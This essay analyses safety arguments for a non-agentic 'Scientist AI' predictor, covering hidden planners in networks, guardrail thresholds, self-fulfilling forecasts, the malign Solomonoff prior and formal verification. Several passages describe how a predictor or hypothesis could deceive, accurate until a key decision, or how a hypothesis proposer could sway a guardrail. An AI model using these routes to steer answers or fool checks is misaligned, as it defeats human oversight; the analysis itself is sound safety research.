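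The derivation also averages over outcomes using the posterior, which is different from scoring a predictor on a record of what happened. If the record is three heads and a tail, a predictor that had memorised it could answer 1 before each head and 0 before the tail, and its loss would be zero. Developers therefore need an objective that takes the prior into account. Bengio and colleagues require their objective, J, to be zero for the posterior and positive for every other set of answers, but they do not derive a particular J that meets this requirement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the same design, describes ways to train networks to approximate the posterior. According to the paper, researchers have tried them only on theories short enough for a fairly small network to write out.

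### One function, many networks

J depends only on a predictor's answers, so two programs that give the same answers have the same J. If the posterior for the coin minimizes J, programs D and A both reach the minimum, although only A plans.

The same is true of networks. In a ReLU network, we can double the weights going into a unit and halve those coming out without changing any answer, because ReLU(2x)/2 = ReLU(x), so infinitely many settings of the weights share the minimum. Settings that differ only in this way carry out essentially the same computation, but a network that runs A's search would also share the minimum with one that applies D's formula.

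Further training would not turn one network into the other. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. At the minimum no adjustment lowers it, so the average gradient is zero for both networks and training tends to change neither. Developers could add a penalty for size or running time, which might favour D's formula, but they would then be selecting for something other than the answers.

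In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes the optimum as the predictor that fits the data and has a small description length. In the papers, however, description length is a property of the theories about the world that the posterior averages over. A short theory can take an enormous amount of computation to apply. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, although perfect play is computationally infeasible and even strong play requires a large network. A preference for short theories therefore does little to limit the complexity of the mechanism that draws predictions from them, and for a game like Go, search is an obvious candidate for that mechanism.

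### What follows at the exact minimum

Bengio and colleagues put the predictor behind a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by a threshold α or more. For example, an increase in probability from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.70.

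A predictor is *dangerous* in their sense if its whole guarded deployment raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. This definition concerns only the effects of the predictor's outputs, so D and A would either both be dangerous or both be safe, and a hidden planner would matter only if it changed an answer.

At the exact minimum, the predictor equals the posterior, so deploying it is safe as long as deploying the posterior with the guardrail stays within the limit. Bengio and colleagues call this condition guardrail adequacy. They have to assume it or check it separately because the guardrail evaluates one answer at a time. Suppose α is 0.1 and each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.09. The guardrail releases all of them, and if their effects add up, the probability of the harm rises from 1% to about 48%.

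They also argue that as training brings the predictor closer to the posterior, the risk of deploying it approaches the risk of deploying the posterior. This needs a small correction for borderline cases. If releasing an answer would raise the log-odds by exactly α according to the posterior, the ideal guardrail withholds it. A guardrail using a predictor whose estimate is always slightly too low will release it, however close the estimate gets. The adequacy condition should therefore require the deployment to be safe whether such answers are released or withheld.

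Forecasts that affect what they predict pose a more serious problem for uniqueness. Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is above one half, depositors panic and the bank fails with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it fails with probability 0.1. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 would both be accurate, so a predictor that could choose between them could make the bank likely or unlikely to fail without losing accuracy.

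Bengio and colleagues avoid this by training the predictor on questions such as "if the released forecast were 0.9, how likely would the bank be to fail?" Each of these has a single right answer. Separate code then chooses which forecast to release, using explicit criteria that people can audit, and it may prefer the safer one. The optimum stays unique because the predictor no longer makes that choice. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) say that ensuring the predictor evaluates such hypothetical releases accurately is still an open problem.

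In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter objected that the equivalent of persistent goals could arise wherever a system's model of the world fails to match reality, even if the system had no hidden goals and never made an inaccurate prediction. The bank example shows one way accurate forecasts could steer events. The definition of danger would also miss some mismatches, because it uses the posterior's probabilities to judge harm. If the posterior wrongly represents something as harmless, a predictor that matches it exactly is not dangerous by definition. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

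### The theorem about imperfect predictors

Their main theorem covers every step of training, including those before the predictor reaches the optimum. It bounds the probability that a training run produces a dangerous predictor. This does not require sorting all programs into dangerous and safe, so undecidability is no obstacle, but for the same reason the theorem does not certify that any particular predictor is safe.

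The proof groups all possible predictors into bands by their loss, for example from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. It uses two constants:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- C_bad is a number such that training never multiplies the dangerous fraction of any band by more than C_bad.

At some step of training, let w_B be the probability that the predictor is in band B, and let d_B be the probability that a predictor in that band is dangerous. The total probability of a dangerous predictor is the sum of w_B × d_B over all the bands. Before training, the dangerous fraction of each band was at most R_shell, and training has multiplied it by at most C_bad. Each d_B is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. Since the probabilities w_B add up to 1,

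Σ w_B d_B ≤ C_bad R_shell Σ w_B = C_bad R_shell.

For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The proof is valid, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as purely algebraic once we grant that C_bad exists. Formally, C_bad only has to be finite, so it can be enormous. If the dangerous fraction started at 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ and training raised it to one in ten, C_bad would be 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁹. The theorem would still be true, but it would only guarantee that the risk was at most one in ten. The safety case therefore depends on Bengio and colleagues' further arguments that both constants are small.

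The proof doesn't depend on what "dangerous" means. If we counted networks instead of sets of answers, we could replace "dangerous" with "contains a planner" and the same proof would bound the probability of a planner. But the reasons for expecting the constants to be small would no longer apply. Training for accuracy doesn't directly favour predictors that cause harm, but it could favour a planner like A's, whose search makes it accurate.

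### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare dangerous predictors are with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to wrongly accept 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is (1/100)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the one-in-100 figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

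*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) uses a similar example from Go. If about one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, a random strategy wins with probability around 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet computers learn to win at Go, because their training rewards winning. The rarity of dangerous predictors among random ones is therefore reassuring only if training gives no signal that points towards them.

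This is why Bengio and colleagues require training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it must not reward or select predictors for what their answers bring about in the world. Formally, if we relabel future outcomes in a way that leaves the prior unchanged, training must treat the relabelled predictors just as it treated the originals. Such a relabelling also leaves the posterior's answers unchanged.

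Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast can influence the direction. The setup is symmetrical between up and down. A predictor with the same symmetry can't steer the number to 5 from wherever it is, since it would have to steer it to −5 as well. But they point out that it could still steer the number to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. So even a predictor that fully satisfies the condition could pursue some targets.

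The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because a network uses the same weights for every question, so one fault can cause thousands of errors. For example, a predictor that gives the same answer to every question predicts the same risk of harm with a chatbot's reply as without it. A guardrail that compares the two risks and has a threshold above zero then accepts all 10,000 replies, and whether users come to harm depends on the chatbot. This fault could be common before training, because networks with small random weights give almost the same answer to every question. Training that covers questions about safety should soon remove it, but R_shell is the worst fraction in any band, including the high-loss bands where untrained networks lie.

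An appendix to the paper gives a sharper bound that treats each band separately, so a bad early band need not weaken the bound for later ones. The sharper bound assumes that dangerous predictors are exponentially rare in each band. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption geometrically, arguing that a band has about as many dimensions as there are possible questions and that a harmful plan needs errors to line up in comparatively few of them. They acknowledge that the rarity could disappear if the harmful errors lay in directions that contain most of the band's predictors. A common fault of the kind described above might produce errors in those directions.

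A low average loss does not rule out such errors either. If the posterior probability of harm is 1/2 and a predictor gives 1/100, its extra loss on that question is about 1.6. If training weights ten billion questions equally, 10,000 errors of this size raise the average loss by less than 0.000002. Bengio and colleagues address this by requiring safety questions to have at least a minimum share of the weight. Each error then adds more to the average loss, but how much more depends on how many safety questions share that weight.

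### An optimizer in the weights

Bengio and colleagues consider that training might produce an optimizer in the predictor's weights that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Their design has the predictor output the hypotheses behind its answers in ordinary language, so that people can inspect them. They concede that this does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model's answers to reflect the information stored in it, because some of its internal representations might never appear in words.

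They argue that a dangerous optimizer would have to either reveal itself in the explanations or cause a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem covers. An optimizer that did neither would not change the answers, so it could do no harm through them. This is a good reason not to require a certificate about mechanism. But it does not rule out harm by other routes, such as someone later retraining the network or reusing part of it for another purpose, and it does not show that the network contains no planner.

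Bengio and colleagues propose testing their assumptions by training many predictors, sorting them into bands by loss and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but they acknowledge that finding none would not certify it. Even billions of random samples could not show that a fraction is anywhere near as small as 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Recognising a dangerous predictor would also be difficult, because the definition refers to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for questions about the real world.

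These concessions make the paper's claim narrower than the headline of its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), published by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the design. The theorem concerns harmful outputs, whatever causes them. A predictor could therefore count as safe despite a hidden agenda that never affected its answers, or count as dangerous because of ordinary errors even if it had no agenda. Below the headline, LawZero does say that the argument is a formal case that rests on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee.

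The claim that a unique optimum leaves no room for hidden goals is easier to defend if goals are defined by behaviour. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and favours behaviour that leads to the preferred outcome. If we judge this from answers alone, an exact predictor has no goals beyond any in the posterior, and A's search makes no difference. Under the structural definition, the claim does not follow even at the exact minimum. Fornasiere and colleagues aim for a system "incapable of holding or pursuing goals", but they acknowledge that the component estimating probabilities might end up with implicit preferences. They expect the required explanations to make such preferences harder to hide.

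### Does good prediction require a goal?

An older argument holds that a powerful predictor must contain something goal-directed, whatever its training objective. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reconstruct this argument in five steps. They discuss a predictor that imitates people by forecasting what they would do, but the argument applies to other predictors too.

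1. To imitate people, a system has to predict their actions.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, namely an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to take control of humanity, if possible, and use all available resources.
5. The part that directs attention will realise this and do it.

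The third step is too strong as it stands. D does not choose what to think about, and a larger program could follow fixed rules about what to consider, as a chess program does if it always examines captures first. But predictors often have too many possibilities to consider them all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that an exact method for working out why the grass is wet would have to add up every combination of weather, sprinklers and anything else that might be relevant. A part that looked for the most useful possibilities could improve accuracy a great deal, and training for accuracy might well produce such a part.

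Cohen and Hutter reply to the last two steps. They argue that an accurate prediction is a short-term goal, while taking control is most plausible as a way to achieve long-term goals. They also argue that the attention-directing part would have no reason to think it could affect the outside world. To choose between actions, it needs a model of their consequences, and the simplest model that fits its experience covers only the computation up to the moment the prediction is ready. None of its actions has ever had a visible effect outside the computer before that moment, and anything that happens afterwards is irrelevant to its goal.

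Cohen and Hutter argue that the wider model needs an extra component, even if a good predictor already has to understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on. A model for choosing actions must also work out what would happen after actions that the system does not take, and a description of the actual Earth doesn't determine how to insert those actions.

This part of the reply is weaker for the Scientist AI. Its training includes questions about what would happen if the software released one answer rather than another, so the predictor has to represent much of the connection between its outputs and the world anyway. The point about short-term goals still applies. A part whose only goal is to make the current prediction accurate gains nothing from events after that prediction is finished, even if it can foresee them.

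Cohen and Hutter's reply addresses whether a predictor is dangerous, and it allows the attention-directing part to exist. If that part compares possible lines of thought and picks the one expected to give the most accurate answer, it is a planner under the structural definition. So even if their reply succeeds, it supports only the claim that a predictor is harmless, not that it has no goals.

The Scientist AI leaves much of this work to a separate component that proposes hypotheses for the estimator to evaluate. Fornasiere and colleagues say this component can meet a lower safety standard, and may even produce self-serving arguments, because the estimator assesses them neutrally.

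At the exact optimum, the component's choice of hypothesis can't affect the answer, because the laws of probability guarantee the same result for each hypothesis. Suppose the question is whether a road will be slippery, and the component proposes considering rain. The estimator gives rain a probability of 0.3, and the road a probability of 0.8 of being slippery with rain and 0.1 without it. The answer is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. If the component proposes frost instead, the estimator gives frost a probability of 0.2, and the road a probability of 0.95 of being slippery with frost and 0.15 without it. The answer is again 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.31.

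An imperfect estimator might put the chance of a slippery road without frost at 0.10 instead of 0.15. The answer would then be 0.27 if the component proposed frost and 0.31 if it proposed rain. A component with an aim of its own could therefore influence the answer by choosing which hypotheses to propose. A guardrail would be vulnerable in the same way if the component could propose the hypotheses that made an action look safest.

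### Would training remove a hidden planner?

Cohen and Hutter also consider a planner that predicts well during training only to preserve itself until deployment. They argue that training would probably gradually remove it. To imitate people, the network must contain a part that works out what a person would do, and during training the planner only has to approve that part's output, which is trivial. Training could therefore repurpose the planner's weights for something more useful, such as recognising exceptions. They don't consider the argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and gets more complicated if the two parts share weights.

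This argument applies to a planner that is separate from the part that makes the predictions. But A's search produces the predictions, so a network that stopped searching would need another way to compute the answer. The pressure to remove an idle planner also exists only while there is loss left to reduce. At the exact minimum, the average gradient is zero, so accuracy alone creates no pressure to remove even an idle planner.

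## A predictor written so that its code can be checked

Undecidability is a problem for anyone who has to judge arbitrary programs. Developers who write their own predictor can avoid it by choosing a program they can prove has the property in question. They can use a language so limited that the property is easy to check, or write the program together with a proof that it has the property.

### Restricted languages

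Some languages guarantee that every program halts by requiring the number of repetitions of each loop to be set before the loop starts. Programs D and A both meet this requirement. So does every gated predictor, so whether a planner ever runs is undecidable even in such a language.

A narrower language can do better. Suppose each program returns one fraction, whose numerator and denominator are built from h, t and positive whole numbers using only addition and multiplication. The denominator must include a constant term so that it is never zero. We can write D in this language but not A, because the language has no instruction for comparing two scores.

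Program equivalence is decidable here as well. To compare D with (2h+2)/(2h+2t+4), we multiply each numerator by the other denominator. Both products are 2h² + 2ht + 6h + 2t + 4, so the programs agree on every history. If the coefficients had differed, the programs would have disagreed on some history, because two polynomials with different coefficients can't match on all whole numbers.

A reviewer who accepts only programs in this language will never approve a planner, but will also reject some programs that are not planners, as any such check must. The language is too weak for most useful predictors. Forecasting anything much more complicated than a coin toss takes comparisons and loops, and developers who use them need a proof that their particular program is not a planner.

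### What the seL4 developers proved

Programmers have produced proofs of this kind for substantial software. One example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. The seL4 developers proved that its C code behaves as a formal specification describes. For some processors, they extended the proof to the binary code that the machine executes. They also proved that the kernel stops an application from changing data or learning other applications' information without permission, and from interfering with their resources. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the main proofs.

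An application running on seL4 can simulate any Turing machine that fits in memory. The proof that it can't alter another application's data still holds, because the proof doesn't require predicting what the application will compute. The developers completed the kernel's functional correctness proof in 2009 and report no functional correctness defects in the 10,000 lines of verified code since then, but they found small defects in every class of unverified code that the kernel relies on.

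According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) and 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, an earlier account of the project, points out that a formal proof establishes exactly what was stated, which may not be what was meant.

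### A certificate for D

To certify that D contains no planner, we first need an exact definition. We say that a program searches over outputs if, on some run, it produces at least two candidate answers, computes a score for each, and compares the scores to choose its answer.

D performs the same four operations on every history. It computes h + 1, then h + t, then h + t + 2, and then divides. None of these operations compares two numbers, so D never compares two scores on any history. A computer could check this argument by reading D's text.

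The certificate depends on several assumptions:

- The definition covers everything that we would want to call a planner.
- Addition and division count as single steps.
- The compiler and the processor carry out D's four operations and nothing else.
- The program that we checked is the one that runs.
- The software around D, which supplies h and t and uses the answer, is outside the claim.

The assumption about division matters because ordinary long division finds each digit of the quotient by looking for the largest digit whose product with the divisor doesn't exceed the amount left to divide. To find the first decimal digit of 4 ÷ 6, we compare 6 × 6 = 36 and 7 × 6 = 42 with 40, and write down 6. Some processors divide in a similar way. Whether this counts as searching for a high-scoring output depends on how we define a candidate and a score. We could avoid the question by having D return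 its numerator and denominator separately.

A verified compiler does not fully settle the assumption about compilation either. CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that its generated code preserves the behaviour of the source program. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what could still go wrong, including errors in the formal models of the source and target languages. But even a perfect proof of this kind covers only behaviour, so a compiler that turned D into A would satisfy it, because the two programs return the same fractions. There is no reason to think CompCert does this, but a certificate about mechanism has to cover the compiled code itself, which for D means reading a handful of machine instructions.

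### Predicting by running every program

Some programs are almost as short as D and much harder to classify. *Solomonoff induction*, named after Ray Solomonoff, is an idealised method that predicts data by considering every computable explanation of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the formal definition. If σᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis number i gives to the data x, the combined probability is

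ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ σᵢ(x), with wᵢ = 2^(−K(i)),

where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints i. Hypotheses with short descriptions therefore start with more weight, and those that fit the data badly lose it.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that no computer can calculate these weights exactly, and that they depend on the programming language used to measure length. Computable approximations do exist. Here is a simple one, which limits each program to L bits and S steps:

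```
predict(x):
    ones = 0
    zeros = 0
    for each program p of at most L bits:
        y = whatever p prints within S steps
        if y begins with x followed by 1:
            ones = ones + 2^(-length of p)
        if y begins with x followed by 0:
            zeros = zeros + 2^(-length of p)
    if ones + zeros = 0:
        return 1/2
    return ones / (ones + zeros)
```

This version of the predictor discards any program that doesn't fit the data exactly. Suppose the data are 0101 and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 repeatedly, while the other is 12 bits long and prints 01011. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the predictor gives a probability of 4/5 that the next bit is 0.

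The text of `predict` contains no planner. It goes through programs and adds up their weights, without ever choosing an answer for its high score, and it always halts. But if L and S are large enough, some of the programs it runs are planners. For example, if the data are a chess engine's moves, the shortest program that fits them may well be one that searches for good moves.

### Hypotheses with aims of their own

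A chess program among the hypotheses does no harm, since it only tries to win at chess. Christiano argued in 2016 that Solomonoff induction would also include hypotheses with goals about what its users do. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

A very short program can simulate a universe with simple laws. If it runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve there. They might work out that their universe is simple, and therefore that someone elsewhere who uses Solomonoff induction will give weight to programs that simulate it. They could influence that person's predictions by controlling the part of their universe that the program prints. They would begin by predicting accurately, so that the program gains weight, and then give a misleading prediction when an important decision depended on it.

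Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify such a universe and a place to read its output. An ordinary hypothesis about our own data may need far more, because it has to specify where in our universe to find the camera or file that the data come from. Xu guesses that the details of the situation in which someone makes an important decision this way take at least a million bytes to describe. In Christiano's scenario, the program doesn't have to contain those details because the simulated beings work them out.

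Cohen objects, in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, that the beings could not find out which part of their universe the program prints. In Cohen's example, the program has 80 output rules with three options each, which makes 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) possibilities, and the beings cannot observe anything that would identify the right one. Christiano replies that most of those rules print nothing useful, and that the beings could write their message in many places at once. Reading data from one particular camera also takes a complicated rule, so the ordinary hypothesis has the same difficulty.

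They also disagree about motivation. Christiano suggests that a civilisation could make the attempt with only 1% probability, which would reduce its hypothesis's weight by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. Cohen answers that beings who act sensibly on their goals don't choose those goals at random. Neither can settle the matter by calculation, because it depends on the relative lengths of programs that nobody can write down.

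The worry may apply to other methods too. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* describes a powerful predictor that reasons about who might be simulating it and what answers they would want to encourage. The predictor only has to take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation; it does not have to run every program.

### Ten extra bits

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* defends the Scientist AI, whose predictions average over theories in a similar way, against Christiano's argument. A theory with a hidden agenda needs extra text to describe it, and each extra bit halves the theory's prior probability. Ten extra bits reduce the prior by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would take many more bits. The paper adds that more research is needed.

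This reply works well against one kind of hypothesis. An honest program and a copy with 10 extra bits of instructions for steering one future answer fit the data equally well until that answer comes, so the honest program keeps 1,024 times the weight of the copy. If no other programs fit, the copy has 1/1,025 of the total weight and can shift a forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points. There are 1,024 ways to fill in 10 bits, and their combined weight could match the honest program's if they all steered the answer the same way, but most would not.

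A shift of 0.1 percentage points can still matter when the predicted event is rare. Suppose the Scientist AI's guardrail is checking an answer, and the honest program puts the probability of harm at 5 in 10,000 if the software releases the answer and 1 in 10,000 if it withholds it. The copy could give a probability of 0 for releasing and 1 for withholding. The weighted averages would then be about 0.0005 and 0.0011, so releasing the answer would look safer. To protect the guardrail, the penalty has to make the copy's weight small compared with the probabilities of harm. In this example, the penalty would have to be more than 10 bits.

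The reply is weaker against the hypotheses that Christiano had in mind. Xu considers the objection that a predictor that turns malign must be more complex than one that doesn't, and answers that the plan to deceive isn't written into the program. The program contains the laws of a universe, and the plan comes from beings who evolve there. We therefore have to compare the program's total length with that of an honest one, because it isn't an honest program with code added. If the program that simulates another universe were 10 bits shorter, the factor of 1,024 would favour it.

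*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also argues that a hidden agenda uses computation. If a neural network with limited compute worked out a plan for taking control, it would have less compute left for prediction, and some of its predictions would be less accurate. This is a better reply to Christiano, because simulating a universe until life evolves takes an enormous number of steps. The step limit in `predict` would exclude such programs if S were small enough, but it might also exclude slow hypotheses with no hidden agenda, such as detailed simulations of physics. The limit also doesn't penalize a planner that finishes in time for the steps it uses to plan.

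Any hypothesis can also mislead the predictor only a limited number of times. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the universal mixture predicts accurately given enough data from a computable source. A simple version of this holds for `predict` if no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total starting weight at or below 1, and if some program of K bits fits all the data. That program keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴷ throughout, so the predictor's total log loss is at most K ln 2.

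This limit allows many bad predictions. If the program that fits has a million bytes, the total loss can reach about 5.5 million. Giving a probability of only 1% to what actually happens adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the loss, so the predictor could do so 1.2 million times. `predict` drops a program as soon as the data contradict it, but one bad forecast on an important decision could be enough to cause harm. A forecast that makes itself come true adds nothing to the loss.

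### Does a program contain the agents it runs?

Whether `predict` is goal-free depends on whether a planner counts only if it appears in the program's text. If so, `predict` passes, because its text only generates, runs and weighs other programs. But a short program that reads A's code from a data file and runs it would also pass, so a developer could easily exploit this rule.

If every planner that runs counts, `predict` fails whenever L and S are large enough for a planner to run. Any predictor that simulates a chess engine to forecast its moves also fails. This rule is safer for someone worried about hidden agents, but it disqualifies many predictors whose planners are harmless.

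We could instead measure how much the planners affect the answer. Suppose the programs that contain planners have a fraction w of the total weight of those that fit the data. If p is the forecast of the remaining programs and q is the forecast of the planners, then

forecast = (1 − w)p + wq.

This differs from p by w|q − p|, which is at most w. If we could certify that w is below one in a billion, we would know that removing every planner would change any forecast by less than that. To calculate w, we would still need a definition of a planner precise enough to apply to each program on the list. With L and S fixed, the calculation for given data is finite, but the number of programs roughly doubles with each bit added to L.

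An operating system built on seL4 can run a hostile application safely because the kernel controls what the application can reach. Isolating each hypothesis in the same way, so that it could only print bits, would not protect the forecast, because those bits determine the forecast that Christiano's simulated beings would want to control.

### What a trusted checker cannot certify

Developers might hand the work of certifying programs to an AI system that people have good reason to trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that such a system must fail on some problems that people can solve. In the 2026 version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan use these definitions:

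- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person can provably solve a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, a system V always halts and reports whether programs halt. Someone writes a program that runs V on the program's own code, loops forever if V answers "always halts", and otherwise returns 0. An accurate V never gives that answer, because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore returns 0. Anyone who assumes that V is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program halts, but V can't certify it.

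The same construction works for planners. A variant of `contrary` starts A's search only if V certifies that the variant never plans. If V is accurate and runs no planner itself, it can't certify the variant, so the search never starts. People who trust V can therefore prove that the variant never plans, even though V can't certify it.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for programs that enter "harmful" states while running. They class this as a semantic property, to which Rice's theorem applies, although reaching a particular state is a mechanism property. The self-referential construction still works, provided V enters no harmful states. For questions about whether a program halts within T steps, they construct a program with a short proof that it does not halt within that limit. An accurate V must answer "don't know" about this program unless V runs for almost T steps. They also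 extend the main result to systems that give probabilities within 0.25 of the truth.

The theorem sets a very high standard for human-level reasoning, since a system fails it by leaving a single problem unsolved. The people in the proof also assume that V is accurate, which V itself does not assume. A second checker that made this assumption could certify the program as easily as they can. Panigrahy and Sharan observe that if developers extend V to handle the program, there will be a similar program that the extended system can't certify. They also note that these are worst-case results, and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. D does not refer to V, so the theorem does not prevent V from certifying it.

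### Checking proofs and stating what to prove

Computers can check proofs far longer than any certificate for D. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that an independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that separate checks gave the same result and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

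The checkers had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis to work with, which mathematicians had already written in Lean, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), their first criterion was that this statement was correct, and experts in number theory had carefully vetted it.

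There is no agreed formal statement of "this predictor contains no goals". Developers would have to choose a definition before they could search for a proof, and a proof checker can't test whether they chose well. If their definition covered only a program's text, they could obtain a valid certificate for `predict` however many planners it ran. Someone would also have to find a proof for any large predictor, which could be very hard if the predictor is a trained network.
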